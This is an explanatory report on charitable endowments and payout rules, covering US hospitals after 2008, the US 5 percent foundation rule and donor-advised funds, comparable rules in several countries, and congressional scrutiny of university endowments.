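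In 2008, a quarter of the hospitals outside larger systems lost at least 7.9 percent of their investments, while another quarter gained 0.5 percent or more. The hospitals with larger than average losses lost the equivalent of about 10 percent of a year's operating costs, and the others lost almost nothing. The size of the loss was unrelated to local unemployment, so later changes are easier to attribute to the loss itself.

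Most hospitals changed little. After a loss equal to 1 percent of operating costs, prices were about 0.1 percent higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. Spending per patient stay did not fall. Uncompensated care did not fall either in the 15 states with usable data, although hospitals control only part of it because the law requires them to treat emergencies. The exceptions were nationally ranked and major teaching hospitals, which insurers can hardly leave out of their networks. Before 2008, the ones that later lost the most had been lowering their prices relative to similar hospitals, and they then stopped. This result is only marginally significant, and it did not clearly hold up when the researchers measured market power another way.

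The average hospital did cut services that lose money. An average financial loss reduced the share of trauma, emergency psychiatric, and drug and alcohol services that a hospital offered by 2 percentage points, or roughly one service for every 17 hospitals. Hospitals continued to offer profitable heart services. An earlier version of the paper, *How do Hospitals Respond to Negative Financial Shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2013), also found that hospitals with large losses delayed buying electronic medical records.

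Three years after the crash, the hospitals that lost most had made up less than a tenth of the gap. At that pace they would need about 35 years to close it. The universities that Brown and colleagues studied cut payouts and staff after such losses, but the hospitals left their reserves smaller. They may have had no choice, since insurers would have resisted higher prices, but the patients and staff of most hospitals bore little of the loss. Together with Duggan's finding, this suggests that a hospital's reserve absorbs good and bad luck much as a company's shareholders do.

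### The case for large reserves

Hospitals earn thin margins on their operations. From 2003 to 2006, the average profit in Dranove and colleagues' sample was 2.8 percent of operating costs, and investment income added 1.7 percent. The American Hospital Association (2023), citing a report by the consultants Kaufman Hall, says the median operating margin stayed negative throughout 2022 as wages and supply costs rose. The association argues that reserves let hospitals cover such losses and borrow at affordable rates.

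The argument about borrowing is sound for any single hospital. Lenders and rating agencies look at a hospital's cash, so a hospital that spends its reserve on charity care will pay more interest when it borrows for its next building. But the argument is partly circular, because the hospital borrows so much in order to keep the reserve. The association also mentions net losses well above $1 billion at some of the largest systems in 2022. Those losses included declines in the value of investments, and only a hospital system with a very large portfolio could lose so much that way.

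The pandemic is weaker evidence for holding reserves than it first appears, because although hospitals lost patients and income in 2020, the government gave them substantial relief. The combined net income of nonprofit hospitals rose sharply that year, according to KFF's *The Estimated Value of Tax Exemption for Nonprofit Hospitals*. The year 2022 was a harder test, but KFF found that most of the nonprofit systems it analyzed still had adequate or strong days cash on hand, while about one in ten did not. Margins recovered in 2023, but Levinson, Godwin and Neuman (2024), in *Hospital Margins Rebounded in 2023*, found that rural hospitals and those with many Medicaid patients were struggling more than others.

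These hospitals have the most to lose from the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025. The law reduces federal Medicaid spending, and about ten million more people will be uninsured by 2034, according to official forecasts. In Dranove and colleagues' data, uncompensated care averaged 4.8 percent of hospitals' charges. If it rose by half, the extra 2.4 points would use up most of a 2.8 percent operating margin, though the 4.8 and 2.8 percent figures predate 2012 and hospitals' circumstances differ greatly. A later rise in charity care would then be poor evidence of generosity, because much of it would be emergency care that hospitals cannot refuse. A large system could pay for this care from its investments for years, but a rural hospital with a few weeks of cash could not, and the community benefit standard does not require the large system to help it.

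## The 5 percent payout rule and donor-advised funds

American hospitals and universities can keep as much of their wealth as their boards consider prudent, but private foundations have less freedom. In US tax law, a private foundation is a charity funded by a few donors, often a single family. Most make grants to other charities, and those that do must pay out about 5 percent of the value of their investments each year or pay a tax on the shortfall.

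### How Congress arrived at 5 percent

Foundations drew suspicion almost as soon as Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller set up theirs, in 1911 and 1913. Gary (2019), in *Private Foundations and Spending Rules*, recounts that a federal commission recommended limiting what foundations could accumulate, but Congress did not act. In 1950 Congress forbade foundations to accumulate an "unreasonable" amount of income, and those that did could lose their tax exemption. The ban failed because nobody could say what was unreasonable, and because reinvested capital gains did not count as income. A foundation holding shares that paid no dividends could therefore grow for decades without accumulating any income. In a 1962 survey, only about a quarter of foundations distributed as much as their annual income.

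In the 1960s Congress was more concerned about donors who still benefited from the money they had given to foundations than about the size of foundations. An owner could give a family company's voting shares to a foundation, claim a tax deduction, control the company through the foundation's board, and keep other shares that paid the family dividends. Congressman Wright Patman spent years investigating such arrangements, and one proposal would have closed every foundation after 25 years. In 1965 the Treasury suggested instead that foundations distribute all their income and, if that income was unusually low, a percentage of their assets. It put the percentage for that year at 3 to 3.5 percent.

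The Tax Reform Act of 1969 was a compromise that let foundations last forever but required them to distribute each year their net income or 6 percent of their investment assets, whichever was greater. According to *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule* (2023), a report by Philanthropy Roundtable, which promotes donors' freedom, policymakers chose 6 percent because they assumed that foundations would earn 8 percent a year and lose 2 percent to inflation.

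Inflation in the 1970s was much higher than that. The Treasury could adjust the percentage, and when it raised the figure to 6.75 percent for 1976, foundations protested that they could not sustain it. Congress fixed the rate at 5 percent that year and ended the Treasury's power to change it.

Foundations still had to pay out all their income if it came to more than 5 percent of their assets, and this requirement became harsher as interest rates rose. If a foundation held $100 million in bonds that paid 15 percent while prices rose by 10 percent, it had to distribute the whole $15 million, although it needed to reinvest $10 million to keep its purchasing power. The requirement also gave foundations a reason to choose investments that produced little income. Congress abolished the income requirement in 1981, which is probably why Rosen and Sappington date the 5 percent rule to that year. An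 IRS study found that foundations then gave less in the short run and more in the long run, though rising share prices probably contributed to the long-run increase.

The rule applies only to private foundations, so universities are exempt. Gary explains that tax law treats schools, churches and hospitals as public charities. Rosen and Sappington instead compare universities with operating foundations, which run their own services and are also exempt, but Gary's explanation fits the statute better.

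In 1969, Congress assumed that charities with many supporters needed less regulation because the public would watch them. But public scrutiny deters private gain better than it deters the accumulation of assets.

### The rule applied to a billion dollars

Take a foundation that owns $1 billion in shares and bonds, a $20 million office where its staff review grant applications, and a $10 million low-interest loan to a housing charity. The office and the loan already serve the foundation's purpose, so the law leaves them out of the calculation. If the foundation had borrowed to buy investments, it could subtract the debt too. Its starting point is therefore 5 percent of $1 billion. (A small allowance for working cash, ignored here, lowers the figure slightly.)

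The foundation then subtracts the tax on its investment income from its required payout. Until 2019 the tax rate was 2 percent, or 1 percent for foundations that paid out a larger share of their assets than they had averaged over the previous five years. Paying out more in one year therefore made it harder to qualify for the lower rate in later years. Congress replaced both rates with a flat 1.39 percent. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for rates of up to 10 percent on the largest foundations, but the final budget law left the tax unchanged.

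| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of investments | 50.0 |
| Minus tax of 1.39 percent on $60 million of investment income | −0.8 |
| Amount the foundation must distribute | 49.2 |
| Minus the cost of running its grant program | −6.0 |
| Grants it still has to make | 43.2 |

The last subtraction is possible because reasonable and necessary administrative costs count as qualifying distributions, the legal term for spending that meets the quota. Salaries for staff who choose grants count, but the cost of managing investments does not. Grants to public charities count if the foundation and its insiders do not control the recipient, and so does money the foundation spends directly on charitable work. According to The NonProfit Times' *A Half-Century of the 5% Rule*, a foundation with $1 billion does not have to make $50 million in grants, contrary to common belief.

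The foundation has until the end of the following year to distribute the money, and it can count any excess toward a later year. A foundation that needs several years to save for a building may also be able to count what it sets aside, if it convinces the IRS that the project requires saving over time. A foundation that distributed only $39.2 million of the required $49.2 million would owe a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, or $3 million, and a further tax of 100 percent if it still failed to distribute the rest.

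The foundation can keep this up forever only if its investment returns are high enough. Without gifts, its purchasing power grows only if it earns more than 5 percent plus inflation. The table assumes 3 percent inflation and uses returns after investment costs.

| Annual return | Value after 50 years, current money ($ billion) | Value after 50 years, today's money ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
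| 6% | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 8% | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 2.6 |

These returns are steady, but real ones fluctuate. A gain of 30 percent followed by a loss of 20 percent averages 5 percent a year but leaves an investor only 4 percent richer after two years. Gary cites the legal scholar Joel Dobris, who studied trusts and university endowments and concluded that a fund should spend no more than 3 percent a year to preserve its capital. Dobris also wondered why everyone had settled on 5 percent, and suggested that the number feels like a compromise.

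### What foundations pay out

*Pay It Forward?* (Galle 2016) uses more than 200,000 annual tax returns to compare foundations that had received a gift in the past five years with those that had not. Foundations with recent gifts paid out about 10 to 14 percent of their assets a year, while those without paid out about 5 percent. A recent gift usually means that a donor is still involved, so the 5 percent minimum matters most at foundations whose donors have died or lost interest, although Congress wrote the rule mainly with living donors in mind.

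Gary reports a similar figure for large foundations, which typically distributed 5.4 percent in 2001. She also describes a foundation that she advises on grants, whose accountant told the board that the foundation would have to make fewer grants because the year's capital gains had raised the tax on investment income. The tax did reduce the minimum payout, but the accountant was treating that minimum as the budget, even though the portfolio had grown and the board was free to give more.

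Some researchers have concluded from this kind of behaviour that foundations might spend more without the minimum. That seems unlikely, given how little foundations distributed before 1969. But the law may not be the reason payouts are close to 5 percent. Universities have no minimum and spend an average of 4.9 percent, so many foundation boards might have chosen a similar rate themselves. Galle's later finding that payouts fell toward the minimum after the last donor's death is better evidence that the rule keeps some foundations from spending less.

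State law can discourage payouts above the federal minimum. Galle found that foundations in states that presume spending above 7 percent to be imprudent were 30 percent less likely than foundations elsewhere to pay out more than the minimum. Cautious boards may prefer to stay well below the 7 percent threshold, although the presumption should not affect a choice between 5 and 6 percent.

### How much foundations could afford

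Defenders of the present rule say 5 percent is the most a foundation can pay without shrinking. Michigan's association of foundations commissioned a study of this question in 1981. Cambridge Associates later took it over and updated it three times, always concluding that the figures did not support a higher rate. Galle objects that the study covered fewer than 50 foundations, most of them in Michigan, and that they had apparently volunteered to take part.

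Using data on 21,486 foundations from 1985 to 2011, Galle calculated an average return of 9.3 to 10.1 percent a year after inflation, depending on the price index. His result differs from the one in Cambridge Associates' 2000 report mainly because of the adjustment for inflation. The firm found returns of 11 to 12.5 percent before inflation, close to Galle's 12.7 percent, but subtracted 5 to 6 percent for inflation, while Galle subtracted about 3. The higher inflation figure would be reasonable for a period that included the 1970s, though Galle says the firm did not explain how it calculated it.

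Foundations' returns also varied widely around Galle's average. The median return was only 4.8 to 5.7 percent after inflation, even when he gave more weight to larger foundations. He accepts that about half of foundations, mostly small ones, could not sustain a 5 percent payout, but argues that Congress has no reason to protect charities that invest badly and could set a higher minimum for big foundations than for small ones.

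The results also depend heavily on the period. Gary cites a survey of 228 foundations whose returns over the ten years to 2015 were between 5.1 and 5.9 percent before inflation. A foundation with those returns and no new gifts would have lost purchasing power after paying out 5 percent a year. A minimum payout of 9 or 10 percent would have reduced its capital by about 4 percent a year even before inflation.

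### Galle on the costs of waiting

Galle does not think that every foundation should be able to last forever, so he does not judge a payout rate only by whether it is sustainable. The public has already paid for part of each gift through the donor's tax savings. If a donor gives $100 million to a foundation and saves $35 million in tax, a 5 percent annual payout takes about seven years to deliver $35 million to charity. The foundation also pays almost no tax on what it earns in the meantime. Galle argues that the delay should produce a benefit worth this subsidy.

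The law professor Michael Klausner argued that discounting future grants treats people as less important because they live later. Galle agrees that their lives matter equally but says a foundation must still compare what it could achieve by giving now with what it could achieve by investing. A million dollars invested at 5 percent after inflation becomes $11.5 million in 50 years. If the same million funded medical research whose benefits grew at 6 percent, those benefits would be worth $18.4 million by then, and people would have benefited throughout.

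Klausner thought that few projects could beat an investment that compounds forever. But Galle points out that few foundations are more than a century old, and that a useful discovery may outlast the foundation that paid for it. The difficulty with Galle's argument is that nobody can measure the return on most grants well enough to tell 6 percent from 2 percent.

He has other reasons for thinking that delay is expensive:

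- Foundations learn from their grants, so an experiment they postpone also postpones whatever they and others would have learned from it.
- If a foundation funds its best projects first, extra money achieves less as the foundation grows. Counting both gifts and investment returns, and before subtracting grants, Galle found that the median foundation's assets grew by 8 percent a year after inflation.
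- Charities usually know better than foundations when they need money. A soup kitchen would rather have $200,000 a year for five years than nothing for four years and then $1 million.

These arguments favour faster payouts, but not any particular rate. Galle says foundations could in principle spend as much as their combined growth from gifts and investments, which averaged 18 percent a year. But that average is more than twice the median, and he found that the largest and oldest foundations tended not to receive new gifts. A payout floor based on the average would quickly shrink foundations that had no donors to replace what they spent.

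### The case for lasting institutions

A calculation that Gary cites compares two equal endowments, one paying out 3.5 percent a year and the other 5 percent. After 24 years the first is spending more each year because it has grown faster, and after 39 years it has spent more in total. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the lower payout is better, because it counts a dollar spent in the thirty-ninth year as equal to one spent in the first. By the same reasoning, an endowment that paid out 1 percent would eventually spend more than either.

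Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, makes a better argument. Foundation staff spend years learning a field and getting to know its experts, and it would be costly to assemble such a group again once the foundation had spent its money and closed. Galle answers that an institution can survive without preserving its first donor's gift if it raises new money, as other charities do. On average, the foundations in his sample raised new contributions equal to 62 percent of their spending. But Brest's argument is strongest for large, established foundations, which rarely receive new gifts.

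Foundations could also save for emergencies, but Galle found that they spent slightly less in recessions. The payout rule contributes to this because the required minimum falls when share prices fall. He estimated that basing the minimum on a three-year average of assets would have raised spending in recessions by about 11 percent, and that temporarily raising the minimum to 7 percent would have raised it by 26 percent. The temporary increase would give the public a specific benefit, more spending in recessions, in return for letting foundations save.

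Gary concludes that 5 percent is about right and that donors should remain free to create perpetual foundations. Donors who don't want a perpetual foundation can set an end date. John M. Olin, for example, wanted his trustees to spend everything within their working lives, and his foundation closed 23 years after he died. Surveys suggest that about 10 percent of foundations have a limited life, often because the founder feared that later trustees would change the foundation's purpose. For most of the others, the legal minimum is the only outside pressure to spend, and donors can easily avoid it by using donor-advised funds.

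### The route around the rule

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor puts in money or shares, takes the full tax deduction at once, and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The sponsor legally owns the money and could refuse, but it has good reason to follow the advice because donors would otherwise take their next gifts elsewhere. Investment firms such as Fidelity, Charles Schwab and Vanguard set up some of the largest sponsors. Because a sponsor with thousands of donors usually qualifies as a public charity, the 5 percent rule does not apply to it or to any of its accounts, even if a single family funds the account.

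Foundations can also give to donor-advised funds. The billion-dollar foundation could send its $43.2 million of grants to a fund's sponsor, and its own directors might advise on the account. The grants would count toward the year's quota even if no working charity had received any of the money, because the sponsor is a public charity that the foundation does not control.

Congress anticipated a similar maneuver between foundations. A grant from one private foundation to another counts toward the minimum only if the second passes the same amount on by the end of the following year. Grants to donor-advised funds carry no such condition. Philanthropy Roundtable describes transfers from foundations to these funds as "legal, albeit rare". A foundation may have good reasons to make one, such as setting aside money for a project that isn't ready yet. But if Congress raised the minimum sharply, the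 transfers might become more common, and new donors could choose a donor-advised fund instead of a foundation.

### Why a high average can hide idle accounts

Sponsors reply that donor-advised funds already pay out much faster than foundations. The National Philanthropic Trust, a large sponsor that long compiled the national figures, reported a payout rate of 23.9 percent for 2023 and said the rate had exceeded 20 percent every year on record. The funds gave charities $54.8 billion that year and held $251.5 billion. Private foundations spent $114.1 billion on grants and expenses, roughly 7.7 percent of the $1.48 trillion they held.

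The payout rate for donor-advised funds depends on which asset total the grants are divided by. Childress (2024), in *Donor-advised fund assets top $250 billion*, reported that the funds' assets grew 9.9 percent in 2023, which implies they began the year with about $229 billion.

| Grants of $54.8 billion as a share of | Payout rate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Assets at the start of the year ($229 billion) | 23.9% |
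| Assets at the end of the year ($252 billion) | 21.8% |
| Assets at the end of the year plus the grants already paid ($306 billion) | 17.9% |

The published figure matches the first method, which gives the highest rate. The method can also change over time. Galle took an average of about 16 percent from the Trust's 2013 report. That average is hard to reconcile with the Trust's later statement about every year on record unless the Trust had changed its formula.

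All three versions are averages, and an average can be high even if most accounts make no grants. A sponsor might begin the year with 100 accounts of $1 million each, none of which makes a grant that year. If a new donor puts in $20 million in March and sends it all to a hospital in December, the sponsor's payout rate by the first method is 20 percent, although it still holds all the money it had in January. Many donors do use the accounts this way, claiming a deduction in a high-income year and giving the money to charity soon afterwards. Their grants raise the average and hide the accounts that donors have forgotten or are building up for their heirs.

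The IRS collects totals from sponsors, not the payout from each account. Galle cites IRS data showing that roughly a quarter of sponsors had an average payout close to zero, though this figure doesn't show how much money those sponsors held. Vance-McMullen, Williams and colleagues, who took over the national count from the Trust, use the same kind of tax data in *The annual DAF report 2025* (2025), so their totals cannot identify idle accounts either.

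Donor-advised funds are also fairly new, and many of their donors are still alive. Galle expects accounts to pay out more slowly after their donors die, as foundations do, but there is no evidence for this yet. Sponsors have little financial reason to speed up payouts, since they usually charge 1 or 2 percent of an account's assets each year, according to Galle.

### Recent growth and proposals for reform

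In 2023 donors put 21.7 percent less into donor-advised funds than the year before and recommended 1.4 percent less in grants, but the funds' assets grew. Individual sponsors have reported strong growth since then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the National Philanthropic Trust had $66 billion in assets in April 2026. Its chief executive credited the stock market and the tax changes of 2025, which gave high earners a reason to donate before limits on their deductions took effect in 2026.

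Grants have risen too. Donors at DAFgiving360, formerly Schwab Charitable, granted a record $9.9 billion in 2025, 28 percent more than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Dafgiving360 donors boost 2025 grants to nearly $10B* (2026). The sponsor presented this as evidence that donors were drawing on their balances instead of leaving them idle. It is good evidence that many donors were, but the total doesn't show how many accounts made no grants.

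Galle wants Congress to close the gap between foundations and donor-advised funds, since a stricter rule for foundations alone would push donors into the funds. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have given donors an immediate deduction only if the money left the account within 15 years. It would also have stopped foundations from meeting their quota with grants that sat in donor-advised funds. The bill expired without a vote. The Biden administration later proposed counting these grants only if the money left the fund by the end of the following year, a condition that already applies to grants between foundations. Congress did not adopt that proposal either.

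In November 2023, the Treasury proposed regulations that would define donor-advised funds more precisely and penalize improper payments from them, including some fees to a donor's personal investment adviser. The regulations would not require any account to pay out a minimum amount. The Treasury had not finalized them when the administration changed in January 2025.

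## How other countries limit charitable accumulation

Like the United States, Canada and Australia require foundations to spend a percentage of their assets each year, and Canada extends the requirement to operating charities. Germany and India instead require charities to spend most of their income within a set time. Japan limits what a charity may hold without a stated use, while England and Wales mostly rely on trustees to explain what their charities hold.

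A hypothetical charity illustrates how far these rules differ. It has investments worth 100 million in local currency, which earn 5 million a year in interest, dividends and rent. Their value has been steady for several years. The charity has no debts and receives no gifts, and no donor has restricted its money.

### Canada's disbursement quota

A Canadian charity must spend a minimum amount each year, called its disbursement quota. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *Disbursement quota calculation*, the quota is 3.5 percent of the first $1 million of property that the charity does not use directly in its activities or administration, and 5 percent of anything above that. The calculation uses the property's average value over the previous 24 months. The example charity would have to spend $4.985 million, made up of $35,000 for the first $1 million and $4.95 million for the other $99 million.

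The average delays the effect of a market fall on the quota. If the charity's investments dropped from $100 million to $80 million just before the year began, and it valued them once a year, its quota would be based on $90 million. It would have to spend $4.485 million, which is 5.6 percent of its remaining investments.

The quota applies to foundations with more than $25,000 of such property and to other charities with more than $100,000. A hospital or university can be subject to it, but its ordinary spending will usually be enough to meet it. Suppose the example charity also ran a clinic that cost $20 million a year, all paid from patients' fees. Spending on the clinic counts, so the charity would meet its quota four times over and could reinvest all its investment income. In practice the quota constrains foundations, much as the American rule does.

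Canada's disbursement quota treats overhead more strictly than the American rule does, since management and administration costs do not count as spending. It is more lenient about timing, because a foundation that falls short can use excess spending from the previous five years or make up the difference in the next year. Until 2010, charities also had to spend 80 percent of the previous year's tax-receipted donations, with exceptions for some gifts.

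Until 2023, when the 5 percent rate took effect, the quota was 3.5 percent for charities of every size. During the pandemic, campaigners contrasted foundations' growing assets with the needs of charities that were short of money, and the government held a consultation in 2021. The roughly 120 submissions were about evenly split between raising the quota and leaving it alone. Parliament enacted the increase in December 2022, according to *CBA Charity Law Symposium Disbursement Quota* (2025), a presentation by the law firm Carters.

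### Australia's giving funds

Australia's rule covers only giving funds, formerly called ancillary funds, which are trusts that collect tax-deductible gifts and pass the money on to working charities. A private giving fund usually serves one family or company, while a public one must seek donations from the public. According to Australian Treasury's *Giving fund reforms* (2025), a private fund must distribute at least 5 percent of its net assets each year, valued at the end of the previous year, and a public fund at least 4 percent. The example charity would have to distribute $5 million as a private fund and $4 million as a public one. A new public fund need not distribute anything for its first five years.

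The government's Productivity Commission recommended a single rate somewhere between 5 and 8 percent. The Treasury tested the range on a hypothetical private fund that received $1 million in 1979–80 and no later gifts, using actual market returns. The fund kept its real value only at 5 percent. At higher rates it gave charities more in the early decades but less over the whole period.

This calculation, like the one Gary cites, gives late grants the same weight as early ones, so the Treasury repeated it with later grants discounted. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, a grant ten years away counts for less than half as much as one today, and the highest payout rate came out best. At 4 percent, the results for all four payout rates converged over the period. Such calculations cannot settle what the minimum payout rate should be, because that depends on how long charities and the public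 are willing to wait.

The Treasury also calculated how long a fund takes to distribute as much as the government gave up in tax on the original gift. A donor in the top tax bracket saves $470,000 in tax on a $1 million gift, and the hypothetical fund took seven to nine years to distribute that much. Galle applied the same test to American foundations.

In February 2026 the government settled on 6 percent for both types of fund, which would require $6 million from the example charity. According to the Australian Treasury's *Boosting support for Australian charities* (2026), a fund earning market returns could last for decades at that rate without new gifts. The government therefore accepted that such a fund may eventually run down. It also cut the notice period for existing funds from the proposed five years to two. In late 2026, the Australian Taxation Office's *Support to double philanthropic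 giving by 2030* still listed the new rate as not yet law.

Funds will also be able to spread their distributions over three years. In the Treasury's example, a fund that owes $100,000, $120,000 and $100,000 could pay $300,000 in one year and $10,000 in each of the others. This would help a charity that needs one large grant for a building more than small annual grants. The consultation paper proposed fixed three-year periods instead of rolling ones, so that one large grant could not offset low payments over a longer period.

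### Germany and India on the use of income

German tax law regulates what a charity does with its income but not its capital. According to *Steueränderungsgesetz 2025* (2026), an article in the foundation newsletter StiftungsBrief, a charity must use its income for its purposes within the two business years after the year it receives it. Small charities are exempt, and the threshold rose from €45,000 to €100,000 at the start of 2026. An older version of the law, which the Council on Foundations published in English, gave charities only until the end of the following year.

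The most important of several exceptions is the free reserve, which needs no particular purpose. According to Haus des Stiftens' *Rücklagen und Vermögensbildung*, a charity may add to it each year up to one third of its surplus from investments, plus 10 percent of its other funds that would be subject to the deadline. The example charity could keep €1.67 million and would have to spend €3.33 million. If the €5 million had come from donations, it could keep only €500,000.

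The law limits how much a charity can add to the free reserve each year, but not how large the reserve becomes or how long the charity keeps it, according to LSB Bremen's *Freie Rücklage*, a guide from a regional sports federation. A charity that adds less than the limit can add the remainder in the next two years. If the example charity kept a third of a 5 percent return every year, its capital would grow by 1.67 percent a year, from €100 million to about €194 million after 40 years. With inflation at 2 percent, that would be worth about €88 million in today's money. The free reserve therefore lets a charity roughly preserve its wealth, but not build it up much from interest and dividends alone.

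Other exceptions let charities keep more. A charity can save for a specific project if its board has approved a concrete plan, though it must release the money if the plan falls through. A new foundation may add its whole surplus to its capital in its founding year and the three years after, according to VereinsBrief's *Mittelverwendung und Rücklagenbildung* (2014). The deadline also doesn't apply to profits from selling one investment and buying another. A foundation that owns fast-growing shares with small dividends can therefore become much richer without having to spend more, a weakness the American ban of 1950 shared.

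India sets a higher share and a shorter deadline. A charity must apply 85 percent of its income to its purposes in the year it receives it, and may keep the other 15 percent without giving a reason. The Income-tax Act 2025, which replaced the act of 1961 in April 2026, retains this rule. The example charity would have to spend 4.25 million rupees and could keep 750,000. A charity that needs longer can tell the tax authorities what it is saving for and set the money aside for up to five years in approved investments. Gifts that donors direct to permanent capital are treated separately, so a charity can still build an endowment if its donors ask for one.

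### Japan's limit on idle assets

Japan gives tax privileges to associations and foundations that qualify as public-interest corporations. Until April 2025, their revenue from public-interest work was not supposed to exceed the cost of that work. This discouraged them from saving even for sensible reasons, such as replacing equipment. The revised law applies the limit over five years and lets a corporation put a surplus into a fund for future public-interest work. The example charity would have to spend about 5 million yen a year on average, minus anything it put into such a fund.

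A separate limit covers assets that have no specified use. A corporation may hold only about one year's worth of its public-interest spending in such assets, so the example charity could hold about 5 million yen. It would have to commit the other 95 million to specific uses, which is easier than it sounds because investments whose returns pay for its public-interest work count as being in use.

Japan's limit comes closer than any other law to defining excess endowment, but it restricts assets without a stated purpose more than it restricts total wealth. A board that can say what its investments are for may hold enough to cover twenty years of spending, much of which would probably be excess under Core and colleagues' benchmark.

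### Explaining reserves in England and Wales

England and Wales do not require charities to pay out a minimum amount. Trustees must generally spend a charity's income within a reasonable time, which has no fixed definition, unless its governing document allows them to keep it. Their annual report must describe their policy on reserves or explain why they don't have one. The regulator, the Charity Commission, does not recommend a standard level of reserves.

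Reserves here mean money that trustees are free to spend on any of the charity's purposes. If donors had given the example charity its £100 million as permanent endowment, it could report having no reserves. Because the money is unrestricted, the trustees would have to justify holding twenty years' worth of spending. They might cite uncertain income or a planned building, and the penalty for a poor explanation is mainly embarrassment.

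The law is stricter for charitable trusts whose terms let trustees add income to capital. Under the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, that power normally ends after 21 years, though the founder can choose their own lifetime instead. A £100 million trust that reinvested a 5 percent return for 21 years would grow to about £279 million before it had to start spending its income. The limit generally doesn't apply to a charity set up as a company, because a company does not hold its general assets on trust.

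### The same charity under each rule

The table also includes a second case, in which the charity owns low-dividend shares and has an income of only 2 million. Amounts are in millions of local currency.

| Country | Required spending, income of 5 | Required spending, income of 2 | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4.985 | 4.985 | The same year, with credit for excess spending in the previous five years or the next one |
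| Australia, private giving fund | 5 | 5 | The same year |
| Australia, public giving fund | 4 | 4 | The same year |
| Australia, both types, proposed | 6 | 6 | The same year, or spread over three |
| Germany | 3.33 | 1.33 | Two further business years |
| India | 4.25 | 1.7 | The same year, or five more for a declared purpose |
| Japan | About 5 | About 2 | On average over five years |
| England and Wales | No fixed amount | No fixed amount | A reasonable time |

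With an income of 5 million, the fixed requirements are fairly close. With 2 million, a Canadian foundation would have to sell investments to meet its quota, while a German one could pay out 1.3 percent of its wealth and keep any rise in its share prices. Income-based rules therefore let a charity reduce its obligation by choosing investments that produce less income. Asset-based rules avoid this, but they can force a charity to spend capital after several bad years.

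### Whether the rules changed spending

Canada's quota increase is the best before-and-after evidence. In *A Rising Tide?*, a study for the charity association Imagine Canada, Lasby (2026) identified about 1,190 foundations that had been paying out less than the new quota would require. In the first year under the new quota, they spent $711 million more than the year before. Lasby attributes 97 percent of that additional spending to higher payout rates, not larger assets.

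Some of the increase might have happened without the change in the law. Foundations' grants vary from year to year, and Lasby selected foundations that had been spending little, so some were likely to spend more the next year anyway. He reduced this problem by giving them credit for excess spending in earlier years, but he did not compare them with foundations unaffected by the change. One very large foundation also accounted for more than a third of the spending above the new minimum.

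The pattern of payout rates is more persuasive. Before the change, these Canadian foundations clustered around 3.5 percent. Afterwards they formed a looser cluster around 5 percent, with a smaller group still at 3.5. The quota seems to have determined their payouts, since it is hard to think of anything else that would have moved them from one legal minimum to the next. American data show the effect of a minimum less clearly, because universities without one also pay out about 5 percent.

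Still, 54 percent of them spent less than their new requirement in the first year. Many were probably not breaking the law, because they could use past or future spending to make up the difference. Investments had also done poorly in the two preceding years. But about half of the foundations that fell short had enough net revenue to cover the gap, so some had apparently chosen to wait. It is too early to know whether the higher quota will stop foundations from growing. From 2010 to 2024, mostly under the old quota, private foundations' investments and other idle property grew 4.3-fold while their spending grew 3.8-fold. Public foundations' idle property grew 3.1-fold and their spending 1.8-fold. The government must review the quota after five years, but Lasby warns that foundations' tax returns do not show how much their investments earned.

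There appears to be no comparable study of Australia's 5 percent minimum for private funds, which dates from 2009, but figures for a single year suggest that many funds treat it as a target. In 2020–21, 49 percent of private funds distributed between 5 and 6 percent of their assets, according to Productivity Commission figures reported in Accountants Daily's *Philanthropy not-for-profit welcomes ATO clarity on PAFs*. They did so even though the Australian Government (2020) had amended the guidelines to encourage extra giving that year and the year before. Most public funds, which have a lower minimum, paid out well above it, perhaps because they keep receiving donations to pass on.

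The wealth manager JBWere, which opposed a higher minimum, says that private funds together paid out 6.7 to 8.1 percent a year over five years. Half of them could still have paid out close to the minimum, since a quarter paid out more than 10 percent in 2020–21. JBWere also argues that the 2009 rules contributed to a sharp fall in the number of new funds. If so, a higher minimum could reduce giving in the long run. But the rules took effect just after the financial crisis, when wealthy people had less to give, and JBWere calls them only part of the cause.

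There seems to be no study comparing charities' spending before and after a change in these rules in Germany, India, or England and Wales. Germany's move from a one-year to a two-year deadline would be a natural case to study. Japan's revised rules took effect only in April 2025, so it is too early to tell whether corporations will use the five-year period to plan larger projects or just to hold more money.

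## Taxing university endowments in the United States, 2008 to 2026

Congress requires foundations to pay out a minimum share of their endowments but has never required this of American universities. Since 2008, members of Congress have questioned universities about their wealth and proposed payout rules, and Congress eventually taxed universities' investment income. The pressure on universities grew but became less tied to how much they spend. The current tax is the same whether a university spends its investment income on students or keeps it.

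### The 2008 inquiry

In January 2008 Max Baucus and Charles Grassley, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to the 136 colleges with endowments of $500 million or more. A survey had just shown that endowments earned an average of 17.2 percent the year before, according to *Senate Finance Committee Questions Colleges with Big Endowments*, a bulletin from NAICU, the private colleges' association. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley* (2008) reprints the letter. The senators asked for ten years of figures on tuition, student aid, investment returns and payouts, and for an explanation from any college that paid out less than 5 percent. They also asked how much of the endowment donors had restricted, how much the college had chosen to set aside, and whether the president's pay depended on the endowment's growth.

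Grassley said the answers would help Congress decide on "a potential pay-out requirement" and would let universities show what they could do voluntarily. Colleges had good reason to emphasize student aid in their replies. The University of Rochester, for instance, reported in *University Responds to U.S. Endowment Survey* (2008) that more than 90 percent of its undergraduates received aid.

Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth announced more student aid between a committee hearing in September 2007 and the letter, and Stanford followed in February 2008. The threat of a payout rule may have contributed, but these universities also compete for the same students, and their investments had done very well.

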